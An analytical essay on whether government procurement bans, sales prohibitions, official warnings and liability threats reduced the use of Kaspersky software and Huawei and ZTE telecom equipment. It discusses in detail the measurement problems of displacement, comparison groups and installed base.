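# Do Procurement Bans and Liability Threats Change the Use of Disfavoured Technology?

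## How governments disfavour a technology, and how to tell whether its use fell

A government that distrusts a foreign technology may stop buying it, tell its suppliers to drop it too, refuse to approve new models, or threaten the shops and platforms that carry it, but it rarely outlaws its use. Since 2017 the United States has taken such measures against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software; Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone-network equipment; DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones; and TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. Since 2025 American officials have used the same measures against AI models. Under almost all of these measures, a private person who already had the product could lawfully keep using it.

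It is hard to establish whether people kept using a disfavoured technology. Government measures differ in whom they bind, so use can fall sharply in one group and hold steady everywhere else. People also stop using products for reasons unrelated to governments, such as a cheaper rival, a lapsed subscription or a change in fashion.

### The instruments, in order of reach

The narrowest instrument is a device ban, which covers an employer's own equipment. In early 2025 several American states imposed such bans on the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one order that covers state employees on state-issued devices, contractors on equipment the state owns or leases, and anyone on the state's wireless networks. A state employee can still use the chatbot on a private phone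 at home.

A procurement exclusion covers only what a government buys next, while a removal order covers products already in its systems. A contractor rule extends either of these to private suppliers, and its reach depends heavily on the exact wording. Courtney's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* sets out the contract clauses that the Department of Homeland Security has used since November 2025, which apply a different test to each product. A contractor may not have TikTok on any device it uses for the contract, including an employee's own phone. It may not supply, or use in the contract, anything with a Kaspersky component. It may not deliver a drone from a listed foreign maker or, since 22 December 2025, fly one for the contract. The rule for Huawei and ZTE is much broader. Under Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, a contractor may not use their equipment as an essential part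 of any system in its business, even one unrelated to government work. This ban applies only to the prime contractor, because the clause leaves it out of the terms that must be passed down to subcontractors.

Other measures act on the whole market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most devices that emit radio signals before anyone can sell them in the United States. It keeps a Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security and refuses new authorisations for anything on the list. Carriers also cannot spend certain federal subsidies on listed equipment. A listing does not require owners to stop using equipment they already have, and previously authorised models can generally stay on sale unless the FCC acts against them separately. The Commerce Department can go further under a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries, by prohibiting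 a seller from supplying any American customer.

A government can also threaten intermediaries rather than a technology's maker or users. The 2024 law on TikTok set fines on app stores of up to $5,000 for each user who obtained or updated the app through them. Finally, a government can issue a non-binding official warning to the whole country.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a breach costs | Who can detect a breach |
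|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban | Staff, and others on the employer's devices and networks | Discipline or loss of access | The employer's IT department |
| Procurement exclusion | Government buyers and bidders | The bid or the contract | The contracting officer, mainly from what bidders declare |
| Removal order | Agencies, and firms that run systems for them | For an agency, trouble with its overseers; for a firm, the contract | Whoever keeps the inventory of the system |
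| Contractor rule | Suppliers, sometimes across their whole business | Termination, a bar on federal work, triple damages for knowingly false claims | The supplier itself, or a whistleblower |
| Covered List | Makers, importers and sellers of new models | Fines and seizure of goods | The FCC, test laboratories, customs officers |
| Sales prohibition | The named company and its resellers | Fines; prosecution for wilful breaches | Anyone who looks at the shop or website |
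| Penalty on intermediaries | App stores and hosting companies | Fines that can grow with the number of users | Anyone with a phone |
| Official warning | Nobody | Nothing | No breach is possible |

Breaches are hardest to detect where the rules are most intrusive. A contractor has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own use of prohibited products, but under the Homeland Security clauses that means checking information it already holds, without any audit. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a proposed rule from the bodies that write federal purchasing law, would extend this standard to every product on a single "do not buy" list. It would also stop counting employees' personal equipment as a contractor's use of Huawei or ZTE gear. The contractor is therefore best placed to find a breach, but it would also be penalised for it. By contrast, a regulator can search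 an app store in a minute.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exporters cannot send American goods, software or technology without a licence. A listing can deprive a company of chips or software, which may make its products worse or scarcer, but an American who buys and uses those products breaks no rule by doing so. The list therefore does not belong in the ranking, although people often mistake it for a ban.

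### The 2018 Act and the Acronis order

For years American agencies dealt with suspect suppliers one at a time. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a standing procedure. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) traces the Act to the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Security Council Rule* (2021) sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

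1. A council of seven agencies, under a chair from the White House budget office, opens an evaluation. Any member can ask for one, as can the head of any agency, and the council can also act on credible information from outsiders. It weighs the product's access to data, the maker's ties to a foreign government, the laws of the maker's home country, and whether the product sends data abroad. Foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order.
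2. If the council recommends an order, it has to explain which milder measures it considered and why they would not do.
3. The company receives a notice and has 30 days to object. The council can withdraw the recommendation if the company has reduced the risk enough. Officials keep the notice confidential unless an order follows.
4. Three officials then decide separately: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the most tightly held classified systems. An order can exclude the company from purchases, require removal of its products, or both. An agency can ask for an exception if it gives a compelling justification. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.
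5. Contractors have to look for the order themselves. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2023) wrote this duty into federal contracts. They search a public government database at least every three months, inquire into their own supply chain, and report what they find, within 72 hours under the Homeland Security clauses. An order that postdates the invitation to bid applies only if the agency amends the invitation or the contract.

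The report in the last step has to give the brand, the model number, the original manufacturer's part number, and whether the supplier made the item or only distributed it. Those details could expose relabelling, the sale of a restricted technology under another company's name, but only once somebody has noticed and reported the item.

According to the National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025), the first order came almost two years after the contract clauses. The order came from the Director of National Intelligence in September 2025, against Acronis, a cybersecurity and data-protection company based in Switzerland. Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces the public entry. The order had no end date, and for its reasons the entry refers to a notice sent to Acronis, which is not public. The order had been active since 11 July, about two months before it appeared in the database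 that contractors were supposed to check.

The order against Acronis covered only intelligence agencies and certain classified systems. Yet the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the whole government, removed Acronis from its online catalogue and announced changes to its suppliers' contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The 2021 rule calls for removal from such shared contracts when orders add up to a government-wide exclusion, but the public list then held one order from one official. This looks like over-compliance, giving up more than a rule requires in order to be safe. Private contractors had a similar motive because no rule defined what it meant to "use" a product in performing a contract, a gap criticised in the National Law Review. A firm with one backup system for federal and commercial work might well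 find it cheaper to replace the whole system than to argue over what counted as use.

Homeland Security has since extended the exclusion and removal of Acronis software to civilian agencies, as the law firm Wiley reported in *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*. In 2026 it used the same power against DeepSeek, as Johnson reported in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Contractors report to their own contracting officers, so the procedure yields no public count of how much Acronis software was removed.

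### What a fall in use can mean

When an official says that a restriction worked, they could mean that the body it covers stopped using the product, that fewer people use it overall, or that the security risk fell. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

If a police department grounds its 100 drones in a country with 10,000 of the same make, it has complied fully, but national use has fallen by one percent at most, or not at all if the department sells the drones to local farmers. The reduction in risk depends on what the drones were used for. If those 100 filmed power stations and the rest filmed weddings, grounding them may remove most of the danger.

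For AI models, use is an even less reliable guide to risk. A company can use a Chinese model on the developer's own servers or, if the developer has published the trained parameters, run a copy itself or rent one from an American host. If the company switches from the developer's servers to the American host, its use does not change and its prompts no longer go to China, but any flaw or bias in the model remains. Risk can also rise as use falls, for instance when an agency removes its antivirus software before the replacement is ready.

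### An invented example

Take 100 users whom a restriction covers, all of whom have the product at the start. Take another 100 who resemble them in every way that matters except that the restriction does not bind them. These are the comparison group, and their behaviour stands in for what the covered users would have done without the restriction. A year later the count is this:

| | Covered users | Comparison group |
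|---|---|---|
| Still use the product openly | 40 | 80 |
| Use the same technology under another name or host | 15 | 0 |
| Have stopped | 45 | 20 |

A survey that asks about the product by name finds 40 users, down from 100. But 15 of the 60 missing users still use the same technology. This is displacement, and counting them reduces the fall from 60 to 45. In the comparison group, 20 people stopped without a restriction, so about 20 of the covered users would probably have stopped anyway. Deterrence, the fall that would not have happened without the restriction, accounts for the remaining 25. An official could truthfully report a 60 percent drop even though the restriction caused less than half of it.

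The figure of 25 is only as reliable as the comparison group. If the two groups of 100 are random samples of larger populations, chance alone puts the plausible range at roughly 12 to 38. Over-compliance can make the figure too low. If 8 of the 20 leavers in the comparison group left because news of the ban frightened them, only 12 would have left anyway, so the restriction made 33 covered users stop, plus 8 people it didn't bind. Displacement can make the figure too high, because covered users may sell their old units cheaply to people in the comparison group who would otherwise have given up the technology.

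When use of a technology is growing, readers can also mistake a restriction that slowed adoption for one that did nothing. If use climbs from 100 to 130 among uncovered firms but stays at 100 among covered firms, the restriction may have prevented 30 adoptions, even though a chart of the covered firms shows a flat line. This mistake is the more likely one for a fast-growing technology like AI, and a before-and-after count of covered firms will not reveal the effect.

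### Old units and new purchases

Describing the use of equipment usually takes two numbers rather than one, one for the installed base (the units already in place when a restriction begins) and one for new purchases. A restriction can act on either, and they change at very different speeds.

Suppose a fleet has 100 machines of one make, each lasting five years, and 20 are replaced every year. If a procurement exclusion cuts purchases of that make to zero at once, 80 of the machines are still in service after one year and 60 after two, and the last one retires in the fifth. After the first year, sales have fallen by 100% but the number of machines in use has fallen by only 20%. Buyers who see the exclusion coming may also stock up beforehand, which raises sales just before the rule and makes the later drop look steeper than it was.

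The Covered List and most procurement exclusions restrict new purchases. Removal orders apply to equipment already installed, and they cost more because someone has to pay for replacements before the old equipment wears out. Use falls sooner for software that depends on subscriptions or updates, because a copy that can no longer renew loses much of its value within months. A downloaded AI model doesn't need subscriptions or updates and doesn't wear out, so a copy already on a company's disk will run until someone deletes it.

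## Kaspersky software: from a federal ban to a ban on sales

Antivirus software recognises many malicious programs by known signatures, so it goes out of date quickly once its maker stops sending updates. Those updates also let the maker change almost anything on the machine. American and German officials feared that the Russian state could force Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, to misuse them. The company has always denied improper ties to any government.

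In 2017 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products from their systems. In March 2022 Germany advised all users to replace the products but did not ban them. In June 2024 the United States prohibited the company from selling to American customers or updating their software. Kaspersky had a large Western business to lose. It held roughly 9% of the American consumer security market in early 2014, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026).

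### The 2017 order and the shops it did not bind

The Department of Homeland Security issued its removal order on 13 September 2017. The order, published by CISA as *BOD 17-01*, gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky-branded products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start. After that, agencies had to report every 30 days until they had removed them all. The order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

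Agencies had little Kaspersky software left to remove. Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017) reports that the Defense Department and Homeland Security itself had wiped it from their networks years before, when the intelligence agencies first became concerned about it. By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had answered the survey, and about 15%, or around 15 agencies, had found some trace of Kaspersky, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *There's a Lot of Suspect Kaspersky Software on Federal Computers* (2017). Officials told Congress that the software had generally come bundled with larger purchases, which made it hard to track.

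Congress then wrote a wider ban into law. From 1 October 2018, the purchasing rule *4.2002 Prohibition* bars the government from using any product that Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part". The same law created the contractor rule on Kaspersky components, which closed the gap for embedded code, at least on paper. According to The Washington Times (2018), the Secretary of Homeland Security told senators at a hearing in May 2018 that many contractors had not known they had Kaspersky in their systems and products. At the same hearing, a senator announced that every agency had complied.

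In the last two weeks of July 2019, Expanse, a company that analyses network traffic, looked for connections to servers that Kaspersky controls. *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* (Brewster, 2019) reported that Expanse found them on two military networks, eight civilian government networks and the networks of 14 defence contractors. Expanse's co-founder thought that most of the software was embedded in equipment from other suppliers. The company also found connections from 19 financial firms and 17 healthcare firms. Brewster places all 36 in the Fortune 100, but Expanse placed them in the Fortune 500 in its press release, which is more likely, since 36 firms from two industries would make up more than a third of the top hundred. Expanse was selling a Kaspersky detection service at the time, so it had a reason to publicise its findings. Axios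 (2019) pointed out that Expanse found no evidence of espionage.

Most of the fall in federal use either came before the order or involved only a few agencies. Use changed much more among people the order did not cover.

Best Buy, the largest American electronics retailer, took Kaspersky off its shelves five days before the order, citing "too many unanswered questions", according to Fortune's *Best Buy Drops This Popular Antivirus Software Because of Russia Hacking Fears* (2017). Office Depot followed on 14 September. It offered to uninstall Kaspersky and install a free year of McAfee, a rival antivirus, even for customers who had bought Kaspersky elsewhere, CIO Dive reported. Staples removed Kaspersky from more than 1,200 stores in October, according to The Washington Times (2017). Security specialists disagreed about whether these steps were necessary. *Confusion hits consumer market over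 US ban of Kaspersky* (Pisani and Nakashima, 2017) quoted a Berkeley researcher who called the federal decision prudent but the software fine "for most everybody else", and a Harvard researcher who thought consumers should uninstall it and shops should stop selling it.

Kaspersky's yearly results give an idea of what this cost. They show the change in net bookings (the value of sales contracts signed) for each region. The figures below come from Kaspersky (2018, 2019, 2020) and the company's published results for 2020. The last column compounds the yearly changes.

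| Region | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Level in 2020 (2016 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | −8% | −25% | −7% | flat | 64 |
| Europe | −2% | +6% | −1% | +6% | 109 |
| Russia and neighbouring countries | +34% | +6% | +17% | +15% | 191 |

The last column is approximate, because the company changed the boundaries of the Russian region and does not seem to have removed currency movements from every year's figures. The pattern is still clear enough. North American bookings fell by more than a third in three years and then stopped falling, while European bookings grew slightly. Worldwide revenue barely moved, from $698 million in 2017 to $705 million in 2018 (revised down from $726 million after an audit) and $685 million in 2019.

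With Europe as the comparison group, the gap in 2019 is about 39 points (64 against 103). This is best read as the effect of the whole affair, not of the removal order alone. Americans were also reading reports that Russia had used the software to find and steal classified documents, and the biggest retailer acted before Homeland Security did. Some buyers only switched to buying online, since Kaspersky's online sales of new licences in North America rose by 8% in 2018, though the regional total still fell by a quarter. Retailers' over-compliance probably hurt Kaspersky more than the loss of federal contracts did.

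### Germany's warning, and how advice becomes a liability

On 15 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned against Kaspersky's antivirus products, which had about 10% of the German market according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022). In its published answers to common questions, BSI explains that a Russian manufacturer could attack its customers itself, be forced to do so, or be used in someone else's operation without knowing it. This reasoning did not depend on any known misuse. BSI recommends replacing the products but says that using them is not forbidden, and it tells companies not to switch off their protection until they have another product ready.

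Ordinary company law can nevertheless make a manager liable for ignoring such a warning.

German law requires directors to act with the care of a prudent manager. If a company suffers damage and fault is in question, executive board members must prove they took that care, and Taylor Wessing notes that the same standard applies to managing directors of limited companies. Their proof must include evidence that they based the decision on adequate information. After March 2022, that information included a public warning from a state agency that a court would presume to be neutral and competent. A director who followed the warning should therefore be safe, but one who kept Kaspersky would need a good reason on file. Taylor Wessing advised companies to document any decision not to follow the warning, and added that cyber insurers were looking into whether they could refuse to pay after a Russian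 attack.

A director may have reason to replace Kaspersky even when the company would do better to keep it. Suppose that switching costs the company €50,000, and that keeping Kaspersky brings a one in a thousand chance of an attack that costs €10 million. The expected loss from staying is €10,000, so the company should stay. But the company pays for the switch, and nobody will call the director careless for making it. If the company stays and is attacked, the director may be sued and the insurer may refuse to pay, so most directors would switch.

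It is harder to say how strong this pressure was in practice. In March 2022 Taylor Wessing knew of no court that had treated disregard of an official IT warning as a breach of duty. B2B Cyber Security reported that Arne Schönbohm, the head of the agency, said "that is negligent for me" at a conference later that year about anyone still using Kaspersky in critical infrastructure or state parliaments. His remark had no legal force, but a claimant's lawyer could quote it.

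Kaspersky failed in court to have the warning withdrawn. The administrative court in Cologne refused an emergency order on 1 April 2022, and the higher court upheld the refusal, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*. A constitutional complaint also failed. By February 2026 the company had still not started proceedings on the merits, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*, which cites the court.

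Kaspersky's main argument, made by Michels in *Call for More Evidence in Cybersecurity*, is that in more than three and a half years no incident anywhere has shown a state or a criminal manipulating its software. Michels adds that the agency's amended statute requires it to work from scientific and technical findings and to remove warnings after six months. Kaspersky also points out that it has processed customers' data outside Russia since 2020. The agency reviewed the warning and kept it, telling heise online that its reasons had not changed.

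The agency and Kaspersky are arguing about different things. The agency warned about what the Russian state could force the company to do in a war, and a clean record is weak evidence about that, since a state would probably save such a tool for a moment when it mattered. But then it is hard to see what evidence, short of a change in Russia, could lead the agency to lift the warning. Taylor Wessing also notes that Kaspersky's answer about data centres does not address the agency's other concern, the software running on customers' own machines. A Russian company's services can also fail without any misuse. In October 2026 Kaspersky's customer portal, VPN and password manager failed worldwide after drone attacks in Russia, according to WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026), although the company said core protection on users' devices kept working.

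bne IntelliNews, citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that Kaspersky's business in Germany shrank by around 80% after a wave of rapid cancellations, and that its office there went from roughly 100 people in early 2022 to about 60 four years later. This is a very large fall for a non-binding measure. The 80% figure deserves some caution, because Kaspersky claims damages in the hundreds of millions of euros and would benefit from a large loss. The invasion would also have driven customers away from a Russian security company without any action by the agency, and the American ban may have contributed during those four years.

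### The 2024 prohibition and Bitsight's count

On 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2019 executive order for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with American customers for antivirus or cybersecurity products from 20 July. From 29 September Kaspersky could no longer send them updates or run its cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network, on their systems. Reselling its software and building its code into other products under another name also became illegal that day. Threat reports, training and advice remained lawful.

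The department also put three Kaspersky companies, two Russian and one British, on the Entity List, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on 12 executives. Customers faced no penalty for continuing to use software they already had, but the law firm Nixon Peabody told them to consider whether doing so would breach their cyber insurance or expose them to negligence claims after an attack. The German warning had raised much the same worry.

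Bitsight, a company that rates other organisations' cybersecurity, could count Kaspersky users by watching connections to Kaspersky's update servers and working out which organisation each internet address belonged to. In *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott reported a baseline for July 2024 of 2,540 American organisations, and 238 of the Fortune 1000 companies. Several federal bodies were also connecting, nearly seven years after the removal order.

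Umbelino and Olcott repeated the measurement after the deadline in *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*. In April 2024, nearly 22,000 organisations worldwide had been in monthly contact with the servers, from more than 7 million addresses. On 30 November, two months after updates to Americans had to stop, about 8,000 organisations and 2 million addresses still were. In the United States, 58% of the organisations had stopped connecting. More than 1,000 had not, hundreds of them technology companies, and 19 American government bodies were still connecting. The falls were larger in the United Kingdom (70%), Germany (69%) and Italy (65%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Organizations Still Using Kaspersky Products Despite Ban*.

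None of these numbers is a clean count of users. Umbelino and Olcott concede that some of the traffic may come from security researchers, or from people testing or spying on the servers. In July they also thought their method likely to miss some users. There are further problems that they don't discuss:

- An organisation counts as a user if a single machine connects, so a bank that has cleaned 9,999 computers out of 10,000 looks the same as one that has done nothing. This may be why addresses fell by about 71% and organisations by only 64%.
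- A forgotten copy will go on calling the server after Kaspersky has stopped answering. Some of the thousand American organisations may have had software that no longer received anything, which is a security problem but hardly a sign of defiance.
- If Kaspersky had moved its updates to addresses that Bitsight did not watch, use would seem to drop everywhere at once.
- In July Bitsight reported more than 14 million addresses over "recent weeks", twice the monthly figure it later gave for April. The two totals may cover different populations, with and without home users for instance, but Umbelino and Olcott do not reconcile them.

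Bitsight also sells customers a way to find Kaspersky in their own and their suppliers' systems, so lingering use is good for its business. The broad finding that use fell sharply but stayed well above zero would hold despite these limitations, though a difference of a few points between two countries might not be reliable. The count ends on 30 November 2024, so it doesn't show whether the remaining American users were slow to switch or had decided to stay.

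### Why Germany is a bad comparison group

Germany had no sales ban in 2024. The BSI said in June of that year that its old warning still stood, and a ban on the American model was not under discussion, according to heise online's *BSI*. However, using German organisations as the comparison group gives an implausible result. American use fell by 58% and German use by 69%, which would mean that the ban made the American decline 11 percentage points smaller.

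The subtraction fails because a comparison group has to be untouched by the restriction and otherwise similar, and Germany was neither.

Kaspersky very probably lost customers in Germany because of the ban. The ban covered American customers anywhere in the world, so it affected multinational companies with one antivirus contract for all their offices. The Entity List and the sanctions on executives affected the Russian parent company as well as its American branch. Purchasing managers in Germany could also see that the supplier was being banned from the country where Bitsight counted the most organisations using its software.

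The worldwide totals are consistent with this. About 14,000 organisations disappeared from Bitsight's count between April and November. If the American total in April was close to the 2,540 reported in July, the 58% fall there accounts for fewer than 1,500 of them. About nine in ten of the organisations that stopped were therefore in countries where the American ban did not apply, or applied only to some local offices of American firms. Umbelino and Olcott attribute the drop to the ban, mainly because of its timing. They don't establish which of these channels caused the drop, and timing alone doesn't prove that the ban was responsible, but it is difficult to think of another event in those seven months that would have hurt Kaspersky in so many countries at once.

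The decline in Kaspersky use that would have happened without the US ban also differed between countries. By 2024, Germans had had an official warning and a war nearby for two years. Italy had required its public bodies to replace or restrict Russian antivirus software in March 2022, and Britain had its own restrictions for government. A German firm that bought a three-year licence in 2021, read the warning in 2022 and decided not to renew would have dropped out of the 2024 count even without the US ban.

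Bitsight's two totals are therefore consistent with very different effects of the ban. If 20% of organisations in both countries would have left anyway, the ban accounts for 38 percentage points of the decline in the United States and 49 in Germany. If instead 10% of American and 45% of German organisations would have left anyway, it accounts for 48 points in the United States and 24 in Germany. Monthly figures from before June 2024 would help distinguish between these cases by showing how fast Kaspersky was already losing users in each country.

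The German figures are also hard to reconcile. If most of the 80% loss of business came soon after the warning, and 69% of the remaining customers then left in 2024, Kaspersky would have lost about 94% of its German business. The two figures match only if Kaspersky had lost about 35% of that business before April 2024. They may measure different things, since Bitsight counts organisations, large and small alike, whereas the *Spiegel* figure is about business and may include households. Either way, the 80% should not be taken as the effect of the warning alone.

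For the United States, a comparison with its own past is rougher but better evidence. North American bookings were flat in 2020 and fell by 25% in the worst year after the 2017 affair. The 58% drop in organisations using the software over seven months is far outside that range, and it came when the law was about to cut off updates, without which the software is of little use. Ordinary turnover and the war since 2022 must explain some of the drop, but deterrence probably explains most of it.

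### A million customers moved to UltraAV

American households left Kaspersky differently, because the company moved them itself. In early September 2024 it agreed to transfer its American consumer customers to Pango Group, a Boston company that sells an antivirus product called UltraAV. SecurityWeek reported the move in *One Million US Kaspersky Customers Transferred to Pango's UltraAV*.

Kaspersky began notifying customers on 5 September. From 17 September it sent out, in waves, an update that deleted its own program and installed UltraAV. Many people had missed the notice, or said they never got one, and found an unfamiliar program running on their computer. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* collected complaints that users could not stop the switch once it had started and that UltraAV reinstalled itself on some computers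 after being removed. Users could avoid the switch only by cancelling their subscription beforehand. Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) defended the method as a way to keep everyone protected at the same price. Pango told SecurityWeek that any extra step would have left many users without antivirus. That was probably true, since few people regularly check their antivirus software.

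This is displacement arranged by the seller, since customers kept paying for antivirus protection but got it from a different supplier. It does not look like relabelling, because UltraAV apparently runs on an engine from Max Secure Software, an Indian company, and the prohibition would have barred Kaspersky from supplying its own code under Pango's name. The outcome was close to ideal for the Commerce Department, because the Russian software was gone from about a million subscriptions by the deadline and hardly any of those customers had to do anything. Office Depot had tried to do the same thing manually in 2017 with its free year of McAfee.

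A survey of these households would accurately show that almost all of them had stopped using Kaspersky, but it would be very weak evidence of how they respond to a ban, because most of them never made a decision. Kaspersky limited the switch to consumer products, so the companies in Bitsight's American count had to find their own replacements. Two months after the deadline, about four in ten were still contacting Kaspersky's servers.

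Umbelino and Olcott report that the switch also worried some security specialists because it gave a little-known program the deepest level of access to users' machines. Kaspersky had remotely replaced the security software on a very large number of American computers in under two weeks. The Commerce Department had justified the ban partly on the grounds that the company had the "capability or opportunity to install malicious software" on its customers' systems.

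## Huawei and ZTE equipment in telephone networks

Even where a government paid for the work, telephone companies have removed Huawei and ZTE equipment much more slowly than Kaspersky removed its software from about a million American subscriptions. Kaspersky did so by sending out an update, but a telephone company that changes suppliers has to send crews up its towers and get the new radios working before it can switch off the old ones.

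American officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy on networks or disrupt them, because a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work. *Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that researchers have found vulnerabilities in Huawei's products. It is unclear whether these were deliberate or ordinary bugs.

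### What a contractor has to certify

Section 889 names five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, the two-way radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The purchasing half of the section, in force since August 2019, stops federal agencies from buying the companies' equipment or systems that depend on it. The contractor half, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from hiring a company that uses such equipment itself. A caterer that serves an army base would have to disclose a Huawei router on the office network of a restaurant it owns elsewhere.

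A 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists what companies have to file:

1. Every bidder checks a government database of excluded companies. It then states whether it supplies covered equipment to the government and whether it uses any itself.
2. A bidder that answers "does not" to both questions has finished. One that answers "does" must give the maker, brand, model number and proposed use for the contract in question, and the contracting officer decides what happens next.
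3. A contractor that discovers covered equipment during the contract, or hears of it from a subcontractor or anyone else, has one business day to report it. Within ten more business days it must explain what it is doing to prevent a repetition.

The officials behind the notice estimate that 987,978 companies file each year and spend a total of 1.84 million hours doing so, or a little under two hours each. They expect 990,206 responses, about 2,200 more than the number of companies. If every company files the basic statement once, the extra responses are further disclosures from roughly one company in 440. That may be because very few contractors have such equipment, but two hours is also too little time to look for it.

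A company that submits a false certificate can lose the contract and its eligibility for federal work, and can be prosecuted. Under the False Claims Act, the general law against defrauding the government, a court can also award triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government paid $2 million on a contract that it would not otherwise have awarded, and a court treated the whole sum as the government's loss, the company would owe $6 million before penalties. The Act covers only knowing violations, but reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge. A company that missed a router after a reasonable inquiry should therefore be safe, but one that signed without asking anybody might not be.

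A company that truthfully reports using Huawei or ZTE equipment may lose a federal contract. If it finds a Huawei switch, the cheapest course is usually to replace it before signing, which leaves no public record. The part of Section 889 that covers contractors may well have led companies to remove a lot of equipment, but nobody has counted how much.

Agencies did not fully comply with the purchasing half either. Corrigan and colleagues report that the Army, the Air Force and the Drug Enforcement Administration all bought covered equipment after the law took effect, in some cases reportedly through the government's own online catalogue of vetted products. Journalists and industry watchers discovered these purchases. Agencies could also lawfully keep equipment they already had, because the section restricted new purchases but did not order removal.

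### Paying small carriers to remove it

Huawei's American customers were mostly small rural carriers, which had chosen its equipment because it was cheap. Congress stopped them from spending federal subsidies on it, then created an FCC-run programme that reimburses carriers for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment.

Congress initially provided $1.9 billion for the programme, well short of the $4.98 billion in approved costs, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). When the FCC approved the projects in July 2022, it could promise carriers with up to two million customers only 39.5% of their costs. In December 2024 Congress let it borrow another $3.08 billion, which covered those carriers' costs in full. The FCC (2026) repaid the loan in September 2026, helped by a radio spectrum auction that raised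 $3.57 billion.

New payments in May 2025 gave the carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish. They had certified 13 of 126 projects as complete in December 2025 and 53 (42%) in June 2026. This rise exaggerates the speed of the work. The December figure was lower than the figure six months earlier because carriers that had already certified completion could use the new money for more work and then had to certify again, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025).

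By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had originally provided. The early shortage of money may still have caused harm. The FCC reimburses carriers for costs they have already incurred, so payments lag behind the work, and a carrier that expects to recover 39.5% of its costs can hardly sign a contract to rebuild its whole network.

By 2026, however, money was no longer the main obstacle. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order of 1 May, extended the deadline for 27 carriers with 65 projects, more than half of the total. The table groups them by the reason the FCC relied on, although nearly every carrier gave several.

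| Main cause of delay | Carriers | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and contractors | 13 | 36 | Pine Telephone's vendor had ordered a central router that did not work with its network |
| Permits and leases | 7 | 16 | Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or tribal land |
| Weather | 3 | 3 | TelAlaska could ship equipment by barge only from about May to September |
| Access to customers' premises | 2 | 8 | Point Broadband had to replace units at 1,500 customers' premises |
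| FCC hold on payments | 2 | 2 | Flat Wireless had destroyed its Huawei equipment but could not finish building the replacement |

Some of these delays were foreseeable. Union Telephone told the FCC that federal and tribal permits typically took 15 months, longer than the year the law allows for the whole job. Another carrier, Pine Belt Cellular, could not work on one tower until the autumn because a migratory bird had nested there.

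Carriers were also competing with other construction projects, some of them federally funded. New Wave Net said that federal broadband programmes had made tower crews scarce in central Illinois, while Pine Telephone and Viaero Wireless, a Colorado-based carrier, partly blamed demand from large carriers for their own crew shortages. Viaero also reported that data centres were driving up demand for the power units it needed, and WorldCell blamed a global shortage of memory chips. In February 2026 a trade association of carriers warned the FCC that rural areas could lose service if the agency held to the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026).

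The number of completed projects is a poor measure of how much Huawei equipment is still in use, because a carrier must remove the old equipment, destroy it and install the replacement before a project counts as complete. At least five of the 27 carriers had already removed all their Huawei and ZTE equipment, and one of them, Advantage Cellular, was waiting for just three pieces of new equipment. Viaero alone accounted for 22 of the 65 extended projects, so the number of completed projects will rise sharply when it finishes. Viaero promised to remove all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026, several weeks after its new deadline of 8 November.

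The FCC wrote in May that it expected to grant no further extensions. It granted four more in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. In September, the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) granted second extensions to four of the carriers that had received extensions in May, the longest until 8 March 2027. One of the four had already removed and disposed of all its covered equipment. Level 3, a larger carrier that received less than 30% of its approved costs, has until May 2027. The FCC's next half-yearly count is due to Congress in mid-December 2026.

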